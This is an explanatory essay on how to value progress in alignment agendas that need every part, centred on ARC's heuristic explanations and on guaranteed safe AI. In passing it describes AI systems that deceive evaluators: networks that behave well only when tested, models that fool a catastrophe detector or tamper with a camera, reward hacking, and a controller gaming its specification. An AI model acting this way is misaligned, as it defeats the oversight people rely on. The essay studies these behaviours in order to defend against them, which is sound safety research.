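# Valuing progress on one part of an alignment agenda that needs every part

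## What it means for an agenda to need every part

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and run them intend. Much of it follows an *agenda*, a research plan that names a goal and the problems, or *parts*, that researchers must solve to reach it. In some agendas each solved part makes AI systems a little safer, while others deliver their full benefit only when every part is solved. Two well-known agendas are of the second kind, at least in their most ambitious form. The first is the search by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, for heuristic explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. A computer could check these explanations like proofs, but they allow default assumptions such as independence. The second is guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

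Suppose a team works on an agenda with three parts, all of them necessary, and solves one after a year or two. How much closer is the goal? Counted by parts, the team is a third of the way there. Counted by researcher-years, the fraction may be much smaller, if the team began with the easy part. Someone who cares only about reaching the goal would ask whether the other two parts can be solved, because if either can't, the team is no closer. Researchers face this question when they choose a problem, and funders face it when they decide whether to pay for the next stage. People who think hard about it reach different answers, but some of the disagreement is arithmetic, which is the place to start.

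### All of the parts, or any of them

Parts combine *conjunctively* when the goal needs all of them (a logical AND) and *disjunctively* when any one of them is enough (an OR). Engineers make the same distinction between series and parallel systems. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines a series system as one that fails if any of its units fails, and a parallel system as one that fails only if all of them do. The textbook chapter from McGraw-Hill (2021) gives a car's brakes as an example of a parallel system, because the car performs successfully if either the front disk brakes or the rear drum brakes work. The chapter treats series and parallel systems as the two ends of a range of "k out of n" systems, which work when at least k of their n units work. A plan that needs every part is at the series end, where k equals n.

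A published agenda may not specify which kind of combination it involves. *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2024) presents ARC's plan as a diagram of problems joined by arrows. An arrow means that solving one problem should help to solve another, and a footnote adds that "it varies from case to case" whether the problems combine conjunctively or disjunctively. The same overview contains examples of both. ARC divides the work on heuristic explanations into formalizing them and finding them. A definition of a good explanation can't be used to explain an actual network without an efficient search procedure, and a search procedure needs a definition of what to search for, so this pair looks conjunctive. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to report what it believes rather than what a person would think) covered many possible approaches, most of which ARC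 no longer pursues. Dropping them left the agenda with fewer ways to succeed but did not make it fail, since only one approach has to work.

The footnote is candid, and it means that readers can't estimate the odds from the diagram by counting boxes. The diagram has also aged, since ARC now reports on its blog that its technical agenda "has developed quite a bit" over about 15 months.

Mixed structures are probably the normal case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines its approach by three parts, all of which it needs: a mathematical model of the AI's effects, a statement of which effects are acceptable, and a checker of proofs that the AI stays within them. But it also describes several ways to build the model, by hand, from data or from physics, and any of these would work if the model were accurate enough for the purpose. An agenda can therefore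 need every part and still allow alternatives within each one.

### Unsolved, infeasible and impossible

A part that nobody has solved may be merely *unsolved*, *infeasible*, or *impossible*. If it is merely unsolved, no one has found a solution yet, which doesn't change the agenda's chance of success. If it is infeasible, a solution may well exist, but no team can reach it or run it with the time and resources available. Because the agenda needs every part, its chance of success is then zero for the present deadline, though a later deadline or cheaper computing could restore it. If the part is impossible, no solution exists and the agenda can never succeed, so work on the other parts is valuable only for what it offers apart from the agenda's goal.

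The literature on guaranteed safe AI has examples of each. Machine-learned models of the world tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations. Dalrymple and colleagues note that, in theory, Bayesian induction solves this problem by weighing a whole distribution of candidate theories against the data. Exact Bayesian induction is infeasible because it typically needs more computation than anyone can supply, and finding a good enough approximation is an unsolved problem. They also consider the objection that the world may be so complex, for instance because of chaotic dynamics, that a sufficiently accurate model is "infeasible even in principle", which in the terms used here is a claim of impossibility. They reject it, partly because an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself be evidence that accurate models can exist. The reply has force, but a dangerous plan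 may involve only a small part of the world, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every effect relevant to safety.

The same part can also be solved for one goal and still open for a more demanding one. Engineers have already written adequate world models by hand for some aircraft controllers, where they know or control the operating environment. For an AI system that deals directly with human users or the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues think handwritten models may never be accurate enough.

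Occasionally, it might be possible to show that a part of an agenda is impossible. ARC's worst-case ambitions, for example, depend on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, which requires every possible behaviour of a network to be explainable, and a counterexample would count directly against it. Most parts have no such clean test, so people fall back on a single probability that combines the three conditions. That probability doesn't distinguish a hard problem from one that may have no solution. A chance of 0.2 may describe a soluble problem that defeats four attempts in five, or a problem that a decent team would certainly solve if a solution existed, but that people think has a 0.8 chance of having none. More money and more teams help only in the first case.

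An agenda can also stop needing a part that nobody has solved or shown to be impossible, because the plan has changed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, discussed capacity allocation, the problem of deciding which aspects of a network's behaviour deserve the limited effort available for explaining them. He called it extremely hard and crucial for explaining anything interesting, and wrote that "we don't know how to do it". In a 2026 reply to the post, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the plan had become much more concrete and that "it looks like we don't need anything like capacity allocation".

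The drawback of the change, according to the reply, is that the agenda now looks considerably more ambitious and the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. A smaller question about capacity also remains in choosing which facts about the training data to model.

### Three parts with invented numbers

The arguments about credit are easier to compare on a single example, an agenda with three parts. Part A has a 0.9 chance of success and takes 1 researcher-year to attempt. Part B has a 0.5 chance and takes 2 researcher-years, and part C has a 0.2 chance and takes 4. An attempt uses up its researcher-years whether or not it succeeds. The numbers are invented, but they represent a common situation in which one part is nearly routine, one is as likely to fail as to succeed, and one is unlikely to succeed and also takes the most work.

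The *odds of the whole* are the probability that researchers solve every required part. If the parts are *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the others, the chances simply multiply:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09.

If any one part were enough, the agenda would fail only if all three failed, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so it would succeed with probability 0.96. If it needed any two of the three, it would succeed with probability 0.55. The parts and the teams are the same in all three cases, so the drop from 0.96 to 0.09 when the agenda needs every part comes entirely from how many parts it needs.

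Solving A and solving C each count as one part of three, but they improve the odds of reaching the goal by different amounts. If the team solved A, the goal still needs B and C, and the odds have risen from 0.09 to 0.10. If it solved C, they have risen to 0.45.

When an agenda drops a part, as ARC's did, the effect on its chance of success depends on what happens to the other parts. In the same example, dropping C raises the chance to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if A and B are unchanged. But if B has to take over C's work and its chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the agenda's chance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the same as before C was dropped.

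### Shared causes

Multiplying the parts' chances of success is right only if the parts are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. A *shared cause* is a fact about the world that makes several parts succeed or fail together. Progress in AI is a plausible example. Dalrymple and colleagues expect better automated theorem proving to make proofs substantially easier to check, and they suggest that language models could write the programs that make up a model of the world. If such tools turn out worse than expected, both parts become harder. The ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi similarly predicted that if ARC fails at the part that deals with facts about a network's environment, it will probably also fail to explain networks in well-defined computational settings, such as a Python interpreter.

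A second invented example shows what this does to the odds. Two worlds are equally likely. Each of three items succeeds with probability 0.9 in the favourable world and 0.1 in the unfavourable one, and the items are independent within either world. Someone who does not know which world is actual should give each item a 0.5 chance of success, but might wrongly treat the three as separate coin tosses.

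| | All three succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable world | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Unfavourable world | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Average of the two worlds | 0.365 | 0.635 |
| Three independent items at 0.5 each | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The plan that needs every item is almost three times as likely to succeed as it would be if the items were independent coin tosses, and the plan that needs only one success is markedly less likely to succeed. This is because each result is evidence about which world we are in. The first item has a 0.5 chance of success. If it succeeds, the favourable world becomes much more likely, and the second item's chance rises to 0.82. After two successes, the third item's chance is 0.89. The product 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is the 0.365 in the table. Failures are also evidence, which hurts the plan that needs only one success. After one failure, the next item's chance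 is only 0.18, so the backup is least likely to work when it is needed.

The same result holds for any set of items that are positively *associated*, as Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) proved in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*. Items are associated if any two measures that never fall when more items succeed have a covariance of zero or more, meaning the measures don't tend to move in opposite directions. The chance that all the items succeed is then at least the product of their separate chances of success, and the same is true for failure. A shared cause that leaves each item's chance of success unchanged therefore helps a plan that needs every item to succeed and hurts a plan that needs only one.

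It can help only so much. *STK3405*, a set of University of Oslo lectures by Huseby and Dahl, gives upper and lower bounds for associated items. For A, B and C, the chance that all three succeed is between 0.09 and 0.20. The upper bound is the chance of C, since the goal cannot be more likely than its least likely part, and the agenda reaches that bound only if A and B succeed whenever C does. So an agenda with one very doubtful part stays doubtful however strongly its parts are associated. If any one part were enough, the chance of success would be between 0.90 and 0.96.

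Safety engineers worry more about the disjunctive side, because redundancy is their standard remedy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects objects with more than one kind of sensor. If two sensors each fail at most once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 10,000. If a single cause, such as bad weather, is behind all the failures of both sensors, they can fail together as often as once in 100 times, and the second sensor adds nothing.

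Progress on one part can also make another harder, and then the inequalities may reverse. A more abstract model of the world may make it easier to state which effects are acceptable and to check proofs about them, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that its predictions may become less accurate. In the extreme case, where two parts each have a 0.5 chance of being solved but solving either one rules out the other, a plan that needs both has no chance of success, although multiplying the chances would give 0.25. Positive association is probably the better default guess for parts that draw on the same science, but no theorem guarantees it for a given agenda.

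People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what a solved part is worth. On the strictest view, it is worth only as much as it changes the odds of the whole agenda succeeding. Advocates of *de-risking*, which means testing with little effort whether a part can be solved before committing to solving it, would begin with the part most likely to fail. Others stress *standalone value*, the worth that a solved part keeps if the rest of its agenda fails. Some funders would rather pay for *parallel routes*, competing attempts at the same hard part of which only one needs to succeed. Some researchers would move the effort out of all-or-nothing agendas altogether and into *partial defences*, safety measures that are each meant to lower the risk, not remove it.

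## ARC's search for heuristic explanations and what depends on what

Almost everything in ARC's agenda depends on whether researchers can explain why a neural network behaves as it does, in a form that a computer can use. Such explanations would make several later problems approachable, and they are the tool ARC meant to solve those problems with. To judge how far ARC has got, it helps to know what an explanation would have to be and which later parts need one.

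### What a heuristic explanation is

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians generally believe it because of a short argument. Given how common primes are among large numbers, there should be infinitely many twin primes if whether one number is prime is nearly independent of whether the number two above it is prime. This independence is an assumption, so the argument could be wrong. ARC's view is that it would fail only if the primes had some further structure, and that finding this structure would let us correct the estimate. ARC wants to reason about neural networks in the same way, in a formal language that a computer can process.

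A proof would give more certainty, but ARC thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Suppose a network contains something like a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out which input leads to a given output. It could then be hopeless to find an input that triggers a dangerous output, or to prove that none exists. A heuristic explanation could still give a probability of a dangerous output by treating the scrambled values as random.

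Unlike many researchers who study the insides of networks, ARC also isn't looking for explanations that a person can read. In its 2025 progress report, *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm called the *estimator* takes the explanation as input and returns a number, such as the probability of a catastrophic output. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* expects that finding an explanation humans can understand is significantly harder than finding any explanation at all.

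The 2025 report gives a simple example of how the estimator could improve on random sampling. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million, and an explanation shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance only by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

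ARC also requires the estimator to be *mechanistic*, which means roughly that it may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs checked. Sampling suggests an average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation predicts an average of 0 should instead return 100/2ⁿ, because the checks change its estimate only for those hundred inputs. The restriction is meant to guard against deception, since a network that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass any number of tests, and an estimator that extrapolates from them will wrongly predict that it behaves well elsewhere.

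### From the root of the diagram to the top

ARC's 2024 diagram has scalable alignment at the top. This means methods that keep AI systems doing what their operators want as the systems become more capable. The two problems below it are alignment robustness and eliciting latent knowledge. Alignment robustness means that a system stays aligned on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report what it really believes.

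Two uses of explanations are meant to connect the root to these problems. *Low probability estimation* means estimating how often a network would produce a rare output, including one that nobody has observed. Developers could then prefer networks with a tiny estimated chance of catastrophe, which would help with alignment robustness. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means noticing that a normal-looking output has arisen in an abnormal way. In the Alignment Research Center post's example, a model may predict a smiling human face on camera because a person is standing there, or because someone is going to hold a photograph in front of the lens. A sufficiently specific explanation of the usual case would distinguish the two, which would help with eliciting what the model knows.

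ARC does not label its arrows one by one, but its descriptions suggest the following.

| Goal | What feeds it | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | A definition of a good explanation; an efficient way to find one | AND |
| Low probability estimation | Heuristic explanations | Needed on ARC's plan, though other methods exist |
| Telling normal from abnormal mechanisms | Anomaly detection; safe distillation, a variant that also needs a formal specification of what to elicit | OR |
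| Alignment robustness | Low probability estimation; telling mechanisms apart | Probably OR |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Telling mechanisms apart | The only route on the diagram |
| Scalable alignment | Alignment robustness; eliciting latent knowledge | Left open |

The bottom row is open because knowing what a system believes could help either by revealing misalignment that appears only on unfamiliar inputs or by improving the signal the system is trained on. ARC doesn't claim that both of the problems below the top must be solved.

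Low probability estimation and anomaly detection are separate routes to alignment robustness, but both start from heuristic explanations. If ARC failed to find these explanations, neither route would work, so having two routes at this middle stage protects the agenda less than it seems to.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since rearranged its plan, and the newer version more clearly depends on several parts all succeeding. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, lists four things the plan needs: estimators for a wide range of computations, tools that detect structure as training adds it to a network, a way to deal with real-world data, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. A fifth part, anomaly detection (MAD), is optional. The author thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (when a system exploits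 flaws in how its developers score it), but also writes that "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work" and that ARC has mostly deprioritized the work.

If that part is optional, the agenda depends more on the standard of good behaviour. Low probability estimation needs something to count as a catastrophe, and ARC's usual stand-in is a *catastrophe detector*, a separate system that judges the network's outputs. The Alignment Research Center report concedes that a network smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it, in which case even an excellent estimate of how often the detector fires would offer little reassurance. The researcher behind the newer account considers the standard of good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda, but suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a system towards a suitable standard.

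### Do explanations exist, and can anyone find them?

The whole agenda assumes that when a network does something a quick estimate would not predict, there is a reason that isn't much longer to write down than the behaviour. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, a name it took from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The evidence for it comes mostly from the history of mathematics and physics. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's returning executive director, argues that when a computation produces a surprising result, people have in essentially every case eventually understood why. Machine learning is the exception. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves maths problems of a given kind, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing the network. ARC is betting that networks are more complex than the systems people already understand, but not different in kind.

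The historical record may make the principle look stronger than it is, because people remember explained surprises better than unexplained ones. Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC did look for exceptions among famous theorems and conjectures, and could nearly always find a simple heuristic argument. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, that for every multiple of four there is a square array of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all at right angles to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the group found no simple reason why it should be. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the explanation, which Matolcsi called an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

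A counterexample would end ARC's worst-case ambition, but ARC could fall back on a narrower claim about networks that a feasible training process produces. If the counterexample were a strange mathematical object, it might never turn up among those networks. A counterexample in an ordinary trained network would be much worse, because it would count against the narrower claim too. It would also be hard to recognise, since failing to find an explanation doesn't show that none exists.

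That difficulty is one reason why the definition of an explanation matters. ARC's earlier attempt to measure the quality of explanations, "surprise accounting", was by ARC's own description informal, with many missing details. Since 2025 ARC has worked with a more concrete standard, the *matching sampling principle*. Suppose someone wants the average output of a network. Running it on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, for every network architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters there is an explanation π, at most proportional to θ in length, that lets G do at least as well in a comparable running time:

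E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

Here M is the network, x is a random input and c is a randomly chosen question about the network. The question is included because π could contain the answer if there were only one quantity to estimate, whereas a short π can't contain the answers to a vast number of questions.

Ordinary sampling already meets this inequality on average in the time allowed, so the principle adds something only by requiring that G be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though its researchers say their opinions about which algorithms qualify are firm enough to guide their work. Anyone can check whether a proposed estimator beats sampling, which is better than having no benchmark, but the part of the agenda that calls for a definition is still unfinished.

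People at ARC doubt the step of finding explanations most. An explanation that takes a thousand times longer to find than the network took to train would be useless in practice. So ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes a comparable amount of time. If it took exactly as long, the developer's costs would double, which ARC thinks is worth it to avoid catastrophe.

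The Alignment Research Center (ARC) originally hoped that explanations would be no larger than the networks they explain, so that a search could find both in parallel. In its post, ARC admits that this isn't quite plausible and gives a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation of some correlation between cells may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC suggests that a search could still find the explanation, because such a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often emerges by chance, and a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should then find it too. This argument is plausible for the Game of Life, but it is a long way from a general result.

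Cryptography poses a harder obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does on given inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC's answer is to watch the training process and record structure as it appears. Matolcsi pointed out that if a company only adapts a base model it trained years ago, ARC can't watch that model's training from the start, and the company might have to train a new one from scratch. ARC's plan would then depend on the company's cooperation as well as on ARC's mathematics.

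In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50", and the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The Alignment Research Center post had already identified finding them as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. It also argued that whatever prevents ARC from finding explanations would probably block other attempts to interpret networks, so a failure would be a bad sign for other agendas too.

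### How capacity allocation dropped out

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the plan. His biggest worry was about facts that a network has absorbed from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, and analysing the network will not recover that history. ARC calls such facts *empirical regularities* and would take them as given. But if an explanation may take anything as given, it could also take as given that the network behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, and this assumption could hide deception.

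ARC's plan at the time was to use a scoring rule that rewarded explanations of important behaviour, and to have the search explain as much as it could before its computing budget ran out. This avoided having to draw a line between what needs explaining and what doesn't. Capacity allocation was the problem of getting the scoring rule right. Matolcsi showed how it could go wrong using the example of a network that encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory connecting them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewarded such explanations would spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and might never reach the facts relevant to deception.

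One proposed remedy was to start from a reliable but slow catastrophe detector and trace backwards to whatever in the network affects its output. Matolcsi agreed that this might make the problem easier in theory, but he knew of no way to do the tracing.

He had a related worry about explanations that appeal to goals. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of putting it there, and in a world full of agents there may be no other concise way to explain things. But "the camera shows the diamond because a competent AI is guarding it" has the same form, and it fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the camera. He never understood how ARC would separate acceptable explanations of this kind from unacceptable ones.

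The researcher who replied to him in 2026 said that ARC is no longer willing to treat any facts inside purely computational systems as brute regularities. It had previously done so for some facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. If losing the queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a particular opponent, ARC now expects to predict that figure by analysis, more accurately than it could by playing out a batch of games. It allows only facts about data from an unknown source to come from observation.

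This is why the agenda doesn't need a scoring rule for importance. A network with a trillion parameters gets one explanation of about the same size, learned during training. The explanation should cover all the structure the network has acquired and help with any typical question about the network. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself. The explanation leaves out the endless unimportant details. The estimator handles those by computing for longer, and it becomes more accurate with more time.

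The change makes the search for explanations harder. Under the old plan, a search could succeed without explaining most of a network, provided it explained the dangerous parts. Now it has to explain everything the network has learned except facts about the outside world. Nobody has argued in detail whether the change improves or worsens the agenda's overall odds. The new plan is at least easier to refute. An unexplained chess fact, which ARC could have classed as an empirical regularity under the old plan, would now count as a failure. This was welcomed in the reply as a way of "succeeding or failing faster". Matolcsi, the critic who knew the old plan best, has not assessed the new one because, he answered, he was no longer close enough to the work to engage.

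Real data is still a required part of the agenda. Jacob Hilton, who leads ARC's research, had already conceded to Matolcsi in 2025 that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities. ARC's current idea is to learn about the data by sampling and about the network by analysis. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. Estimating the centre from samples and then calculating the network's average output over the whole curve gives a smaller error than averaging the network's outputs on those samples.

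The Alignment Research Center (ARC) justifies treating the network differently from nature on the grounds that gradient descent has optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised nature that way. The argument seems weaker when the inputs come from other AI systems, which have had the same kind of training. ARC says it has spent very little time on these problems, though it now sees them as a series of bounded technical questions.

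### Vaintrob's objection to the root

Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to AI safety from mathematics, objected to the diagram in a comment soon after ARC published it. He thought heuristic arguments were productive to study but doubted that they belonged at the base of everything else. He compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's hope of building all of physics on cellular automata, simple grid systems like the Game of Life. Wolfram can draw arrows from his ideas to every part of physics, but the arrows are not evidence that physics is built on cellular automata, even if cellular automata are interesting.

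In Vaintrob's reading, heuristic arguments generalise statistical independence: they are a way of deciding which parts of a system to treat as noise or as unrelated to each other. The best account of a neural network may not take that form. Networks probably depend on particular features of the world and of learning that nobody understands yet, and researchers might do better to discover those features case by case. He asked, for example, what independence assumption would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in a network that recognises or generates images. ARC had no guess, and he thought a healthy research programme should have some guesses at that level of detail.

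Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and did not claim to rebut it fully. He defended with some confidence the broad idea that it is worth looking for mathematical explanations of network behaviour and trying to use them. He was much less attached to the narrower versions, and thought ARC had focused too much on the most specific one in the past. Vaintrob replied that they largely agreed, though he still wanted to develop theory from simple, realistic examples instead of starting from full generality.

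If "heuristic explanation" covers almost any mathematical account of a network, as in Hilton's answer, then some such account probably exists, but there is less reason to expect it to support low probability estimation or anomaly detection in particular. The matching sampling principle partly fixes this, because it requires explanations that help estimate averages, and low probability estimation is a task of that kind. It helps much less with anomaly detection, which nobody at ARC has managed to state as a precise conjecture.

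### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC's best evidence concerns estimators for networks with random weights. It had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models, and *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, describes the move to simpler networks. By late 2025 ARC had reported an algorithm that was competitive with sampling at estimating the chance that a random point lies on the positive side of every plane in a random set. Versions of the method also worked for random logical formulas and for a quantity called the permanent in matrices of random 1s and −1s.

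The fullest result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simplest kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting value. The task was to estimate the average output of one particular network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through it.

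The method follows the distribution of values from layer to layer, describing each distribution by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The cumulants of the inputs are known exactly. A matrix multiplication changes them by a simple rule. For the nonlinear function, the algorithm uses a series approximation and drops the higher terms. It tracks cumulants up to some order K and returns the mean after the last layer. A higher K takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer on a wide network.

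For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm is faster by a factor of n, needing time proportional to n/ε², if the target error is small enough and the nonlinear functions are polynomials. Their experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and networks up to 256 units wide. At that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4, although the theory predicts that they would beat sampling again on a wider network.

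These comparisons count arithmetic operations and leave out those a better implementation would avoid. In the present code, minor operations take up most of the running time, which looks like an engineering problem. The dependence on depth is more serious, because Wu and colleagues don't know whether any such method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. They also don't know whether one can do so on narrow networks at high precision.

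The results on rare events bear most directly on safety, because ARC wants to estimate the chance of catastrophes nobody has seen. The team changed the last nonlinear function in four-layer networks so that the average output became the probability of crossing a threshold. With the same computation as their algorithm, sampling could process only 5,695 inputs, so it did worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

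A network with random weights has learned nothing to explain, so the explanation π in the matching sampling principle is empty. Wu and colleagues have shown that an estimator can beat sampling when it needs no explanation, but this is so far little evidence about whether anyone can find the explanation of a trained network. In their one attempt at training, they used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that this may be because their guarantees apply to random networks and not to partly trained ones.

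The closest ARC had come to a trained network by late 2025 was one with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained. For some weights, the low-order cumulants are no longer the largest, so the method for random networks fails. ARC's approach is to supply certain tables of coefficients as the explanation, π. ARC believed it could learn these tables alongside training, but it had only partly solved the problem of turning them into an estimate.

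The Alignment Research Center (ARC) account says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of the wider problem of detecting structure and using it to improve an estimator. Its author thinks that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any "will be a huge red flag".

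## Guaranteed safe AI and its three parts

Unlike ARC's plan, guaranteed safe AI tries not to depend on understanding what happens inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the framework in 2024, and it covers a family of projects, including the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK funding agency ARIA. The AI can remain a black box, but someone has to prove that its actions will have acceptable effects. That proof needs a world model, a specification and a verifier.

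### What the guarantee is about

In the formal definition, a policy π is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions given what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next, because the modellers may not know the right probabilities. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

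Even a perfect verifier would establish only a fact about the policy π and the mathematical model m, because ψ(π, m) doesn't refer to the actual world. A separate condition in the definition connects the proof to the world by requiring the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. No proof can establish that the model meets this condition, or that ψ measures what people care about, so the model and the specification limit how much a proof is worth.

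### A power grid with one part wrong

Suppose an AI controller for a regional electricity grid decides every five minutes which power stations to turn up and which lines to switch. The world model consists of power-flow equations, ranges for demand and wind, and equipment failure rates. The specification requires that the chance of any line exceeding its rated load or the grid's frequency drifting too far be below 1 in 10,000 per day. The controller proposes a schedule, the verifier looks for a proof that it meets the specification, and the operator runs the schedule only if the verifier finds a proof.

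Now suppose the engineers wrote the model before thousands of homes installed batteries that start charging whenever the price falls. One night the price falls, the batteries switch on together and a line overloads. The proof was valid, but it assumed a grid without these batteries. Without a world model, the verifier could only check the controller's commands, for instance that it never opens more than two circuit breakers at once, and couldn't check whether those commands would keep the lights on.

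The specification also has a gap, because it doesn't mention customers. On a cold evening, the schedule that is easiest to prove safe may cut off a town, since this takes load off the lines. The model predicts the blackout correctly, and the verifier approves the schedule. A more capable controller makes this worse, because it is better at finding schedules that pass. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks safety in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure.

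Without a verifier, the operator could simulate the grid for 10,000 days. If no line overloaded, the daily failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, three times what the specification allows. More simulation would lower this bound, except where the model gives only a range of values without probabilities. But the controller may still be safe, and the operator knows that the guarantee is missing. An error in the model or the specification is more dangerous than a missing verifier because the operator has a proof and trusts it.

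Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid controller takes 288 steps a day and about 105,000 a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 0.9997 for a day and 0.90 for a year. Even the daily figure is too low for the specification, which requires an ε of roughly one in three million. These figures are worst cases, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an overload, but they show how accurate a model must be before the proof, rather than the model, limits the guarantee.

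### Whether the levels soften the AND

The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law; 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
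| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties; 4: logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts; 5: AI-written pieces that people have audited | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1–3: increasingly systematic tests; 4–5: automated search for failures | 6–7: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound bound on the chance of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

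The need for all three parts to be strong is loosest for the specification. A level 3 specification can support a full-strength guarantee about something small, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. A weaker world model can also give a weaker guarantee instead of none, provided its uncertainty enters the calculation, as ε does above. Developers can also mix levels within one system, modelling the sensors more rigorously than the people. There is less room for a weak verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Below that, the operator has evidence of safety but no bound that holds after a finite amount of checking.

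A high level on one part doesn't make up for a low level on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an error in the proof is one in a million, the chance that the model is badly wrong is 1%, and the chance that the specification omits something important is 5%. The guarantee could then fail with a probability of up to about 6%, and making the proof a thousand times more reliable would barely change that figure. The levels let researchers aim for an easier guarantee, which is valuable, but any particular guarantee, including the ambitious one, still needs all three parts to be good enough for it.

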